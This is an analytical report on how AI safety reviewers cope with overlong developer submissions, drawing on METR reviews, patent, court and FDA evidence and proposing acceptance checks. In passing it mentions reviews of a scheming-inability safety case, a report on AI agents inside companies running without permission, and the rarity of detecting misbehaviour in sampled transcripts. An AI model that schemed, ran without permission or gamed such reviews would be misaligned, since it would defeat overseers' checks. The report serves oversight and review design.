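- work = reviewers × (words ÷ words read per hour) + links × hours per check × checks per link

On these figures, one more link adds an hour to the team's work, as much as 14 more pages that everyone reads. A submitter who cut 300 pages of background and added 25 links would slightly increase the reviewers' work.

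All the rates are assumptions, and changing one of them can reverse the answer.

| Change to the assumptions | Hours of work | Hours available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 567 | 540 | 27 short |
| The team divides the reading, so only one person reads each page | 456 | 540 | 84 to spare |
| One reviewer checks each link instead of two | 367 | 540 | 173 to spare |
| Each check takes 20 minutes | 433 | 540 | 107 to spare |
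| Each check takes 45 minutes | 767 | 540 | 227 short |
| Reviewers spend six minutes on every page | 1,090 | 540 | 550 short |
| Reviewers manage five useful hours a day | 567 | 450 | 117 short |

Reading speed matters most. At 240 words a minute, a page takes about a minute and a half, which is long enough to learn what is on it. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each page, to follow the argument and test a figure here and there, needs 230 hours for the 2,300 pages. Three such reviewers need 690 hours, which exceeds their capacity before they open any of the evidence, although part of that time would count as checking. It probably makes more sense to read everything quickly once, then slowly reread only the pages behind each load-bearing claim (one whose failure would overturn the conclusion).

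The half hour per check is the least certain figure. Some links lead to a number in a table, which a reviewer can confirm in two minutes. Others lead to an experiment whose design the reviewer has to understand before judging the result. A team can get a better estimate by timing checks of ten randomly chosen links, which takes about five hours, or 1% of its capacity. The plan fits within that capacity if checks average 28 minutes or less. Ten is a small sample, and a single difficult experiment can double the average. The team should therefore keep timing its checks and repeat the calculation after the first week.

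Each added reviewer also has to read the submission, so only part of their time goes to checking. A fourth reviewer with 180 hours would spend 56 of them reading and have 124 left for checking, which is still enough to turn the 27-hour shortfall into a 98-hour surplus. Giving the original three reviewers two more working days would also close the gap.

A team should also do the calculation separately for each subject that needs its own expert, because reviewers can't always do each other's work. Suppose 200 of the 400 links concern cybersecurity, and only one of the three reviewers is a security specialist. After reading, the specialist has 124 hours left and needs 100 of them to check those links once. Nobody on the team can do the second check competently, even if the other two reviewers have hours to spare.

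The 567 hours leave out two large items. One is the 50,000 test transcripts, which would take 1,667 hours to read at two minutes each, three times the team's whole capacity. Reading a random sample of 500, at six minutes each, takes 50 hours. Sampling is a good way to measure common behaviour but a poor way to find rare events. If the model misbehaves in 1% of the transcripts, the reviewers have a 99% chance of seeing at least one case, but if it misbehaves in only ten of the 50,000, their chance is about 10%.

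The other item is the work after the checking: writing the review, questioning the submitter and dealing with the replies. The time this takes is easier to judge from real reviews.

### How long real AI reviews have taken

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports that six reviewers each spent about one day a week for three months on one round of review of a single public paper, a Google DeepMind safety case. It puts the total at about four person-months, which is roughly 80 working days, or 480 hours at six useful hours a day. The team in the example has 90 working days between them to review a submission of 2,300 pages.

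Barrett and colleagues spent some of the time on background reading about safety cases and the review method, so a practised team would be faster. But they also had very little contact with DeepMind, which saved them time on questions and answers. An incomplete submission can take as long to review as an overlong one, and the reviewers had to supply several things that the paper lacked, including a definition of "severe harm".

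METR's review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report began on 6 March, when the company shared a non-public supplement with a small METR team. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April and two finished versions on 27 April. The second version took account of corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. The review took 37 weekdays, seven more than the example team has for an entire submission. METR also had a head start, because Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions during an earlier review of the same report.

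These dates show how long the work lasted but not how many hours it took, since the team may have had other duties. They still give a rough guide to how much time a review needs after the first draft. METR had its draft on the 28th weekday and finished on the 37th, so about a quarter of the period came after the draft. If the example team reserves a quarter of its capacity for this later work, it has 405 hours left for 567 hours of reading and checking, and its shortfall grows from 27 hours to 162.

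The largest of these efforts is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was at the company from 12 August to 29 October, together worked about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees, and held about fifteen interviews. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the number of people with access at six, so most presumably worked part-time. Anthropic gave them equipment and a place to work, and describes their access as "employee-like" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

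Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 140 working days, or 840 hours if we again assume six useful hours a day. That is more than one and a half times the example team's hours, and METR spent them mainly on one question. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores. Different ways of analysing the index give between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier rate, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

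The answer is still uncertain after 840 hours, and more hours might not have reduced the uncertainty much. Anthropic and METR researchers were both unsure how to interpret much of the internal evidence. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the public version, so outsiders cannot repeat the work however much time they have. The number of hours available is therefore a poor measure of a review's quality if the reviewers cannot get at the evidence.

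| Review | Effort | What the reviewers covered |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | About 80 person-days | One public safety case |
| METR, February risk report | A small team over 37 weekdays | One section |
| METR, inside Anthropic | About 140 person-days | The pace of AI research at one company, and one section of the August risk report |
| Example submission | 90 person-days | A 300-page report, 2,000 pages of appendices and 50,000 transcripts |

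The comparison is loose because the real reviewers chose their own methods and went deeper than checking links. Still, none of these teams tried to cover anything close to a whole submission of that size. A plan that allows 90 person-days for such a submission needs a good explanation of what the reviewers will leave out.

### Deadlines and the pace of releases

Governments may have less time than this. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). Thirty days is about 21 working days, in which three people can do 378 hours of work. Checking the 400 links twice would take longer than that, even if nobody read the report. Six people could read the report and check the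 links twice in the same period.

Thirty days is the maximum, and the order concerns access to the model. Any time officials spend running their own tests leaves less for reading the developer's documents. Other outside testers have had less time. METR, for example, had 10 business days with Claude Opus 5.5.

Reviewers may have enough time for any single review but not for all the reviews they have to do. The Free Systems index shows an average of three new models a month. If each came with a submission like the example, reviewing them would take about 1,700 hours a month. One person has about 126 hours a month for this work, so a reviewing body would need 14 people who did nothing else and never took leave. Most submissions would be shorter than the example, so this estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

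A government institute's total headcount is a poor guide to its review capacity, because some staff run tests, draft rules or manage other people, and those who review may have several files open. A better measure is how many hours named people with the right expertise have set aside for one submission. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, makes a related point about METR's arrangement with Anthropic. According to EconoTimes, she thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

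A slow review may deliver its warning after the next release, when the warning is much less useful. As part of its work inside Anthropic, METR also assessed one section of the August risk report, which covered the company's models as of 15 July. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, 113 days after that date. It judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had published a card for newer models, and it released two more models four days later.

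One way to ease the conflict is to review companies on a regular schedule instead of at each model release. METR tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what could be disclosed, and then wrote one public report about the risk that AI agents inside these companies could start running without permission. METR plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

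A regular schedule lets reviewers reuse what they learned last time and keeps a launch date from becoming their deadline. But a model released just after an assessment may go months without an outside check. The trial was also lenient in ways unrelated to time. Companies could withdraw without anyone announcing it, and METR admits that, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies, it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

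### What too little time does to decisions

The capacity calculation shows when a team is short of time, but not how the shortage affects its conclusions. The team might make random mistakes, become more suspicious, or approve more. Little research on AI reviews addresses this, but there are records of large numbers of decisions by other kinds of reviewers.

The best evidence comes from US patent examiners. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman studied 1.4 million applications filed since March 2001 that had reached a final decision by July 2012. The Patent Office gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a pay grade. Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 examiners through their careers and compared each one's decisions before and after promotion. Supervisors generally assign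 applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners do not simply get the easier ones.

| Pay grade | Hours per application, simple tools | Hours per application, AI | Rise in the share of applications granted, compared with GS-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 points |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 points |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 points |
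| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 points |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 points |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 points |

From the lowest grade in the table to the highest, the time per application falls by about half and the share granted rises by 18.6 percentage points. Part of the rise comes from examiners' growing experience, but Frakes and Wasserman still find a rise of about 10 points after accounting for it. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most work because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents.

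The extra patents seem to have been weaker. Inventors who got a US patent from a more senior examiner were less likely to get one for the same invention in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. This is indirect evidence, since a foreign office can also be wrong.

The main weakness of the design is that promotion changes more than the time examiners have. In the last two steps, examiners gain the right to sign decisions without a colleague's approval, which might make them more lenient. That right cannot explain the rise at the lower grades, where a colleague still had to sign. But among the smaller group of examiners observed at every grade, the first two increases are too small to rule out chance, although the overall rise is again about 10 points.

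Patent examiners approve more applications when they have less time because they have to grant a patent unless they can give a reason to refuse it. Finding that reason takes hours, while approval needs almost no explanation. The same would probably happen in an AI review if a release goes ahead unless the reviewers object. If the developer has to convince the reviewers first, a shortage of time should delay the release instead.

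More time would probably change many decisions. Frakes and Wasserman later estimated that doubling patent examination time would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019). They put the cost at $660 million a year, which applicants would pay through fees, and the savings in legal and application costs at more than $900 million, according to the legal review site Jotwell. Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI reviews, where the main benefit would be avoiding a rare disaster, which is much harder to price.

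### When one flood weakens other reviews

Overload can also spread from one file to unrelated ones. In *Lightened Scrutiny*, Huang (2011) studied US federal appeals courts after the Justice Department sped up its handling of deportation cases following the attacks of 11 September 2001. Tens of thousands of immigrants appealed, mostly to two regional courts, the Second and Ninth Circuits, whose caseloads grew by more than 40%. Caseloads at the other courts changed little, so those courts could serve as a comparison.

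Huang looked at ordinary civil appeals, over matters such as copyright and civil rights, rather than the immigration cases, which might have differed in quality from earlier ones. In both flooded courts, judges began to overturn lower courts' decisions less often. In the neighbouring Third Circuit, the number of reversals stayed about the same.

A second episode supports the same conclusion. By early 1998, five of the Second Circuit's 13 seats were vacant, and reversals fell. Reversals rose again when the Senate filled four of the seats later that year. Politics is an unlikely explanation for both the fall and the rise, because the departures and the new appointments each increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents.

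The study covers only civil appeals, and Huang had little information about individual cases. He could not tell whether the judges, their clerks or some change in procedure produced the effect. A lower rate of reversal also does not prove that the appeal courts made more mistakes, since some of the earlier reversals may have been wrong. But it is hard to see why immigration appeals would have improved the lower courts' civil judgments. The most likely explanation is that the appeal judges looked at them less closely.

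The courts' formal standards of review did not change during this period, so parties to civil cases had no way of knowing that their appeals were getting less attention. Huang contrasts this with a publicly announced change, which people can object to. In October 2005, the Second Circuit stopped offering oral argument in most asylum and deportation appeals and said it was doing so to relieve its workload.

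If AI reviewers work on several submissions at once, a flood of documents from one developer may lead them to check another developer's claims less carefully, even if the second developer's file is short and well organised. A review body that calculates capacity separately for each submission will miss this problem unless it also adds up the hours it has promised to all of them.

### Decisions close to a deadline

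The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months of an application, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law obliges it to meet these targets, but average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

Carpenter, Avorn and Zucker studied whether the deadlines had affected safety. Harvard Magazine reports that they looked for changes in the pattern of approvals across all the new drugs the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. Drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to later have safety problems than drugs whose review ran past it. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx shortly before its deadline, and the drug's maker withdrew it in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

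The FDA rejected the findings and published its own figures, which CTV News describes. These also showed somewhat more withdrawals among the drugs it approved just before the deadline, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Janet Woodcock, the agency's drug chief, said, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready." The researchers rechecked their statistics and stood by them.

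Both sets of figures point in the same direction, but how much confidence they deserve is disputed. Few drugs are withdrawn for safety reasons, so a handful of cases can decide whether a result is statistically significant. The drugs approved before and after the deadline may also have differed from the start. Reviewers with serious doubts about a drug may have let the deadline pass while they investigated, and that extra caution could explain part of the better record of late approvals. This is weaker evidence than the patent study, which compared the same examiners when they had more time and when they had less.

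The FDA's deadlines were targets that it could miss. If its reviewers rushed anyway, AI reviewers may also rush under a voluntary 30-day framework, especially once a company has announced a launch date.

### How far this evidence applies to AI reviews

None of these studies measured document length. The Patent Office cut the time allowed for the same kind of application, the courts received more cases, and the FDA had a fixed deadline. Document flooding adds pages without adding review hours. In each case reviewers have less time for each point they need to check, so it is reasonable to expect similar effects from document flooding, though this is an inference.

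The size of these effects probably does not carry over to AI reviews. Patent examiners and judges make thousands of fairly similar decisions, many of them routine. AI reviews are rare, and the reviewers may put their names to the result and face criticism from other experts, so they have more reason to resist pressure. METR's review of the February risk report shows that a small team with limited time can still tell a developer that its evidence is inadequate. But AI reviewers often have to work out what would count as enough evidence, whereas patent examiners know their field's standards well. AI reviewers may therefore need more time per claim, and nobody knows how much is enough.

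The direction of the effect is a safer guide than its size. In the patent and court studies, people with less time more often let the claim or decision stand, and they gave no sign that they had checked it less thoroughly. The drug study is consistent with this. A reviewing body should expect its overworked teams to do the same unless its rules prevent it.

### What to do when the hours fall short

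The simplest protection is to decide in advance what happens to claims that nobody has had time to check. If the team lists them as "not checked", and the board or regulator is not allowed to treat them as approved, the developer no longer benefits when reviewers run out of time. The developer then has a reason to send less material or agree to a later date.

A team that cannot get more time or people can narrow its task, as METR did when it reviewed one section of the risk report. It should do this openly, as the Second Circuit did with oral argument, and name the parts it left out. Otherwise readers will assume the review covered everything.

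The order in which reviewers check links matters even when they are only slightly short of time. After reading, the example team has time to check 373 of its 400 links twice. If it works in page order, the last 27 links in the report go unchecked, and a submitter who guesses this can put a weak claim there. If three of the 400 links support claims that the report's conclusion depends on, checking in random order leaves a 19% chance that at least one of the three goes unchecked, while starting with those three ensures that they are all checked.

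Some checks also matter less than others. Suppose the team double-checks only the 100 most important links and checks the other 300 once. This cuts the work from 400 hours to 250 and brings the total to 417, just above the 405 hours that remain after the team reserves a quarter of its capacity for writing and questions. Dropping the second check on 24 of the 100 links would close the gap. However, with only one check, a reviewer's mistake on a less important link will probably go unnoticed.

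The same calculation can also be used to judge a finished review, given the number of reviewers, the number of days they worked, and roughly how much material they had. Suppose two people signed off the example submission after ten working days. They had 120 hours, and reading everything once would have taken 111. The remaining nine hours allow 80 seconds for each of the 400 links, assuming they spent no time on a second check or on writing the review. They could not have checked the report's evidence in that time, though they may have formed a sound impression of the report.

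## Making the submitter organise the material

A submitter already knows its own files, so a review body can save its reviewers much searching by refusing to start until the submitter has organised the material. US courts have had a rule on this since 1980, and the FDA turns away applications that lack required parts. Both have handled far more paper than any AI developer's report contains.

### What Rule 34 requires

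In a US civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other during a pre-trial stage called discovery. Under Rule 34(b)(2)(E) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the party handing over documents can either deliver them in the order in which it normally keeps them or organise and label them to match the categories in the request. According to Scheindlin (2009), in *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Collins & Aikman Corp.*, the committee that drafted this wording wanted to stop parties from deliberately mixing critical documents with others to hide their importance.

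A party must hand over electronic files in the form in which it ordinarily keeps them, or in another "reasonably usable" form. The committee's notes, reproduced in e-Discovery Team's *Rule 34*, add that a party with searchable files should not convert them into something harder to search. Since 2015, a party that objects to a request has had to state whether it is withholding anything as a result. The party making the request must describe with "reasonable particularity" what it wants.

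This part of the rule doesn't limit how much a party can send, so judges have to decide whether the recipient can find what it asked for.

### How judges have applied the rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, accused David Stockman, the former chief executive of Collins & Aikman, of accounting fraud. Stockman asked for documents in 54 categories, including the evidence for particular allegations. The SEC sent him 1.7 million documents in 36 databases and suggested that he search them. The documents came to 10.6 million pages. At a minute and a half per page, one person would need 265,000 hours to read them.

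The SEC's lawyers had sorted the important documents into about 175 folders, arranged by factual allegation. They refused to hand these over, arguing that the selection would reveal their legal thinking. The judge, Scheindlin, disagreed. She reasoned that the folders would reveal little more than the allegations the SEC had already published, and she thought it plainly unfair to make Stockman search ten million pages for documents the SEC had found.

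She also rejected the SEC's argument that it had delivered the documents as it normally kept them. Companies have good reason to keep routine records, such as contracts and payrolls, in order, but an investigation collects papers from many places, and the SEC had left them in "large disorderly databases". The SEC had to give Stockman the folders that matched his requests.

An AI developer probably has something like those 175 folders, because somebody had to choose which results its report cites. Reviewers should ask for that person's working list before asking the developer to prepare anything new.

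Giving reviewers access to everything does not replace such a list. The law firm Sidley describes the 2023 case *Flynn v. Love*, in which Michael Flynn, who was representing himself, invited his opponents to "come and copy" 30 boxes of documents from a storage shed without saying where the shed was. Magistrate Judge Carla Baldwin told him to look for the relevant documents himself. He then produced some of them as PDFs of up to 2,625 pages, longer than the example submission's report and appendices combined. Baldwin gave him 30 days to organise and label the documents and made him pay his opponents' legal fees for the motion. A developer does much the same as Flynn if it gives reviewers a login to a database of 50,000 transcripts without saying which ones support which claim.

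An index can matter more than the number of pages. In *Valeo v. Cleveland Die* (2009), a company sent more than 270,000 pages with two indexes, which listed who had held each file, where it was stored and its title or email subject line. The recipient complained that the file names were deliberately bland and asked the judge to make the company sort the documents into 28 categories. The judge refused and held that a large volume does not by itself justify making the sender do more, according to *Magistrate Judge Declines to Compel Plaintiff to Categorically Organize Documents* by the law firm K&L Gates.

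Five years later, in *Venture v. Barrett*, another court rejected a delivery less than a sixth of that size, about 41,000 pages in folders with no index. K&L Gates's *Back to Basics* lists the minimum the court required for each document: whose files it came from, whether they kept it on paper or digitally, an assurance that it is in its original order, and a general description of the filing system.

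The *Valeo* judge also warned that making a company break up and regroup its files would invite accusations of hiding things. For example, a developer that moves its best test results into a folder for reviewers may separate them from the failed runs stored with them. Reviewers can avoid this by asking the developer to leave the files where they are and supply an index to them.

### Senders who had not read their own documents

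Some senders cannot organise their documents because they have never looked at them. In *Blythe v. Bell* (Gale, 2012), a dispute over control of a sock company, the defendants hired a local computer firm to search their email. They sent the results on two hard drives without reading them, making an index or keeping a copy. The drives held about 3.5 million documents. Attachments were separate from their emails, and the recipients could search only the file names. The recipients' lawyers needed four days and five computers to index the second drive.

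When the defendants finally did the job properly, they removed nearly 2.3 million duplicates and the irrelevant material. That left about 300,000 documents, less than 10% of the original delivery.

The drives also contained about 1,700 documents to or from the defendants' own lawyers, which a party can normally keep confidential. Gale ruled that the defendants had lost that right by taking too little care, and agreed with an earlier court that a party sending more documents should take more precautions. AI developers have a similar reason to read transcripts before sending them, since some may contain customers' data or usable instructions for causing harm.

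A small sample can show that a sender has not checked for relevance. In *Raymond James & Associates, Inc. v. 50 North Front St. TN, LLC* (Pham, 2020), a landlord sent about 800,000 pages after removing only confidential material. The recipient looked at the first hundred documents and found that 49 were completely irrelevant, including emails about renovating a tattoo parlour in Ohio. The landlord blamed the broad search terms the recipient had insisted on. Pham rejected this excuse because the court had ordered the landlord to review the results, and granted sanctions in part. The amount remained open because the landlord argued that word searches would have removed the irrelevant files more cheaply than hiring lawyers to read them, as the recipient had done.

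### When the request causes the flood

A request for everything may bring in more documents than anyone can read. In *Murphy et al v. Minnesota Department of Human Services et al* (Thorson, 2018), the department sent its opponents 169,476 documents 38 days before the end of discovery, by which time they also had to finish questioning witnesses. The documents ran to 2,599,281 pages, or about 68,000 for each remaining day, and made up 72% of everything the department had sent so far. The recipients asked the judge to punish the department.

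Thorson refused, and would not call the delivery a "document dump", because she saw no sign that the department had added irrelevant files. The recipients had fought for records going back to 2009 and had received them, and she advised them to "be careful what you ask for". The department had also not broken any clear order, since the court's schedule set no deadline for most of the documents.

She blamed both sides for never establishing how many documents were coming. The department had promised a "substantial production" without giving a number. Its opponents expected far less because of an earlier estimate of about 70,000 documents, which seems to have covered only emails. They never asked what the estimate included, and they did not ask for more time when the documents arrived.

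An AI review team that requests "all safety evaluations" may end up in the same position. It should instead name the claim it is testing and the model version, and ask for the results that support or contradict that claim. Before it agrees to a deadline, it should ask how many pages and files to expect and set a final date for submitting them.

### How the FDA handled 26 million products

The FDA checks applications for new tobacco products before its scientists judge the evidence. At the acceptance stage, staff check that an application meets a minimum standard. At the filing stage, they check that it contains the material the scientists need. The agency can refuse an application at either stage.

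Since 2016, the FDA has treated e-cigarettes as tobacco products, so most of them are illegal to sell without its permission. It delayed enforcement to give manufacturers time to apply, and a court eventually set a deadline of 9 September 2020. By then more than 500 companies had applied for over 6.5 million products, according to FDA (2021). The number was so large partly because each combination of flavour, nicotine strength and size counts as a separate product. Many more applications came later.

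| FDA decision | Products | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at acceptance, by September 2021 | Over 200,000 | Failed the first check |
| Refused at filing in one letter, August 2021 | About 4.5 million | No adequate environmental assessment |
| Denied after a look at the evidence, by September 2021 | Over 946,000 | Not enough evidence that flavoured products help adult smokers |
| Refused at acceptance in one letter, February 2023 | About 17 million | No environmental assessment |

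The 2021 figures come from *Perspective* (Zeller, 2021), written by the director of the agency's tobacco centre. By March 2023, the FDA had decided on more than 99% of nearly 26 million products and authorised 23 e-cigarette products and devices (FDA, 2023). It disposed of more than 80% of the total with two letters. The companies that received them had both left out a required document, which staff can notice without judging any science, and both were free to apply again.

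But the agency took eleven months from the deadline to send the first of these letters. Products with a pending application could generally stay on the market for up to a year, so an incomplete application could keep a product on sale for almost as long as a complete one. A first check is much less useful if it comes late and the submitter benefits from the delay.

The checks also left more than a million flavoured products to review. As the US Supreme Court recounts in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025), an internal FDA memo of July 2021 called it a "fatal flaw" if an application had neither a long-term study nor a carefully controlled one. The agency replaced the memo in August, then withdrew the replacement days later. It had told companies that their plans for keeping products away from children would be critical, but decided not to evaluate those plans "for the sake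 of efficiency". In its first wave of decisions, it rejected about 1.2 million products from 320 applicants.

Companies sued, and an appeals court ruled against the agency. In April 2025, the Supreme Court overturned that ruling, finding that the agency had been consistent enough about the evidence it wanted. It sent the case back for the appeals court to reconsider whether ignoring the marketing plans had affected the outcome.

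The FDA then lost a related case, *NicQuid, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). In August 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit set aside the agency's refusals of several companies' products. The judges found that staff had in effect refused every flavoured product that lacked a study comparing it with tobacco-flavoured ones. They called this a check-the-box exercise and held that the agency should have proposed such a rule publicly and taken comments first. The FDA replied that it had assessed NicQuid's application individually.

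By law, the agency has 180 days to decide on an application. NicQuid applied in 2020 and was refused in May 2024. It won in court more than two years later, but the case then went back to the agency, so the company still had no final answer almost six years after applying.

The August ruling concerns US administrative law and comes from one regional court, so most AI reviewers have no duty to follow it. They can still avoid the same dispute by publishing the grounds for returning a submission before anyone submits, and by limiting the first check to whether the required material is there and usable. They can assess the strength of the evidence in the full review.

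### An acceptance check for the example submission

Before full review begins, reviewers can run a short acceptance check and return a submission that fails it. The three reviewers could use the following check for the example submission.

| What the submitter supplies | How reviewers test it | Ground for return | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| An index of every file, with its source, date and the claims it bears on | Look up 50 appendix pages and transcripts, chosen at random | Five or more are missing from the index or have nothing to do with the listed claim | 3 |
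| A list of changes since the last version | Compare ten supposedly unchanged sections with the old text | A result or risk rating has changed without appearing on the list | 3 |
| An exact location for each piece of cited evidence | Follow 20 of the 400 citations, chosen at random | Two or more do not lead to the evidence | 1 |
| A signed statement of the weakest points | All three reviewers read it | Nobody senior has signed, or a question has no answer | 3 |
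| A note of anything withheld | Compare it with gaps in the report | It is missing, or does not give the subject of what is withheld | 1 |
| Searchable files without duplicates | Run a duplicate check and ten test searches | Reviewers cannot search the text, or duplicates make up over 5% of the files | 2 |

The tests take 13 hours. Writing a notice to the submitter might take another two, so the team can finish within one working day and use less than 3% of its capacity. The thresholds are judgment calls, and a team should adjust them after its first few submissions.

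The index should give the test name, model version and outcome for each transcript. Testing software probably records all three already, so a developer should be able to produce most of the index automatically. The version matters because a result from an early model may be weak evidence about the one the developer wants to release.

In the signed statement, the submitter lists the three claims it is least sure of, the results that count against its conclusion, and the relevant tests it did not run. It also states how many of the risks it identified remain unresolved. Anthropic already discusses doubts about its own alignment assessment at length in its June card, so at least one developer should find the statement easy to write. The person who signs should have the authority to delay the release, because a junior employee may not know this information or feel free to disclose it.

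Testing a sample of 20 citations is a good way to catch careless work. If 80 of the 400 citations are wrong, the team has a 94% chance of finding at least two in its sample and returning the submission. If only four are wrong, the chance is about 1%, so a careful submission is unlikely to be returned. The team still has to check the load-bearing claims one by one during the review, since the sample can easily miss a single false citation.

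The check can save more time than it takes. If exact locations save five minutes on each of the 800 checks the example team planned, the 15 hours spent on this check save 67 hours, which turns the team's 27-hour shortfall into a 25-hour surplus. If the team also reserves a quarter of its capacity for writing and questions, it is still 110 hours short. Good organisation reduces the time reviewers spend searching for an experiment, but not the time they need to understand it.

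### Can a submitter game the check?

A submitter can meet every requirement and still mislead. It can give files bland titles, as the recipient alleged in *Valeo*, or use the signed statement to admit three trivial weaknesses while leaving out a serious one. It can also copy the last accepted submission and change the numbers.

Reviewers can make it riskier to leave a serious concern out of the signed statement by separately asking the developer's internal reviewers what worried them most. If their answers include a serious concern that the statement omits, the review team has reason to examine that part of the submission closely. At the end of the review, the team can also publish the statement beside its own list of the weakest points. This would give a developer that expects to submit again some reason to be candid, though nobody has tested whether it works for AI reviews.

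Acceptance means only that the material is complete enough to review. The notice of acceptance should say no more than that, because if a developer can announce that its submission "passed" the first stage, some readers will take this as a finding about safety.

### Who pays for the delay?

The review period should begin only when the team accepts the submission, so that reviewers don't lose time when they return a faulty one. Suppose the example developer needs seven working days to fix its index. If the review deadline stays the same, the three reviewers lose 126 hours, almost a quarter of their capacity, because of the developer's mistake. A submitter that wanted a hurried review could even send a poor index on purpose.

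Developers also need protection from delay. An understaffed review body might return files just to gain time, or find a new fault after each correction. It can prevent this by promising an answer within two working days, listing every fault in a single notice and returning submissions only on the published grounds. If one appendix has a fault, reviewers can start on the rest while the developer corrects it.

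Preparing an index also costs money, and the expense will be harder on small developers than large ones. The judge in *Valeo* thought that organising files to match each request would often be an unfair burden. But the company in that case had to hand over files from its ordinary business, whereas an AI developer chooses what to put in its safety report. If the developer cannot say why a file is there, it can leave the file out and offer to provide it on request.

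### What reviewers can do without a judge

Courts can punish a party that floods its opponent with documents, and the FDA can refuse permission to sell a product. A team that reviews an AI developer's documents by invitation can do neither. The developer can ignore the team's notice, release the model anyway or look for a less demanding reviewer.

This weakness is real but smaller than the court cases suggest. Judges mostly told the sender to redo the work properly. Stockman got his folders, and the senders in *Venture* had to supply searchable text and either labels or details of where their files came from, but paid nothing towards their opponent's costs. Flynn paid fees only after the judge had told him more than once what to do. If the developer wants the review, a voluntary reviewer can get a similar result by not starting until the material is in order.

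Legal powers also have limits in practice. By September 2021, the FDA had sent 170 warning letters to companies that together had listed more than 17 million e-cigarette products without applying for permission. Zeller conceded that the agency could not act against every illegal product.

A voluntary reviewer's power comes mainly from its name, which a developer may want to mention when it releases a model. Before the reviewer sees any documents, the two sides can agree in writing that the reviewer may publish the date and reasons if it returns a submission, and that the developer will not describe a returned submission as reviewed. A reviewer that depends on the developer's goodwill for future access may still hesitate to publish a refusal.

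The check has much more force when someone else has to rely on the review. A board can refuse to consider a release until the reviewers have accepted the file, and a government customer can write the same condition into a contract. The developer then has to organise its evidence before it can get a decision, even though the reviewers cannot punish it.

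## Setting length limits

An acceptance check makes a submission easier to search, but it can leave reviewers with just as much to read. The obvious remedy is a maximum length, which the US government has tried with environmental reviews for almost fifty years. Its experience suggests limiting only the part of an AI safety case that every reviewer must read, while the developer still supplies the rest.

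### Page limits on environmental impact statements

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires US agencies to write an environmental impact statement before they build, fund or approve a project that is likely to affect the environment significantly. The statement must describe the effects and compare alternatives. Under 1978 rules from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office responsible for these reviews, its text "shall normally be less than 150 pages", or 300 for unusually complex proposals.

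Most agencies exceeded the limit. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020) found that 656 final statements averaged 661 pages without appendices, with a median of 447. These figures include material that the guidance did not cover, such as tables of contents and lists of authors. In the 2018 statements, the main text alone still averaged 489 pages.

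The government then made the guidance stricter without changing the numbers. The 2020 version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Page limits*, dropped the word "normally" but let a senior official approve a longer statement in writing. Congress removed that exception in 2023. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a statement "shall not exceed" 150 pages, or 300 for a proposal of "extraordinary complexity", not counting citations and appendices. The same law sets a two-year deadline. If an agency misses it, the project's sponsor can go to court and the agency has to explain the delay to Congress, but the law attaches neither consequence to the page limits.

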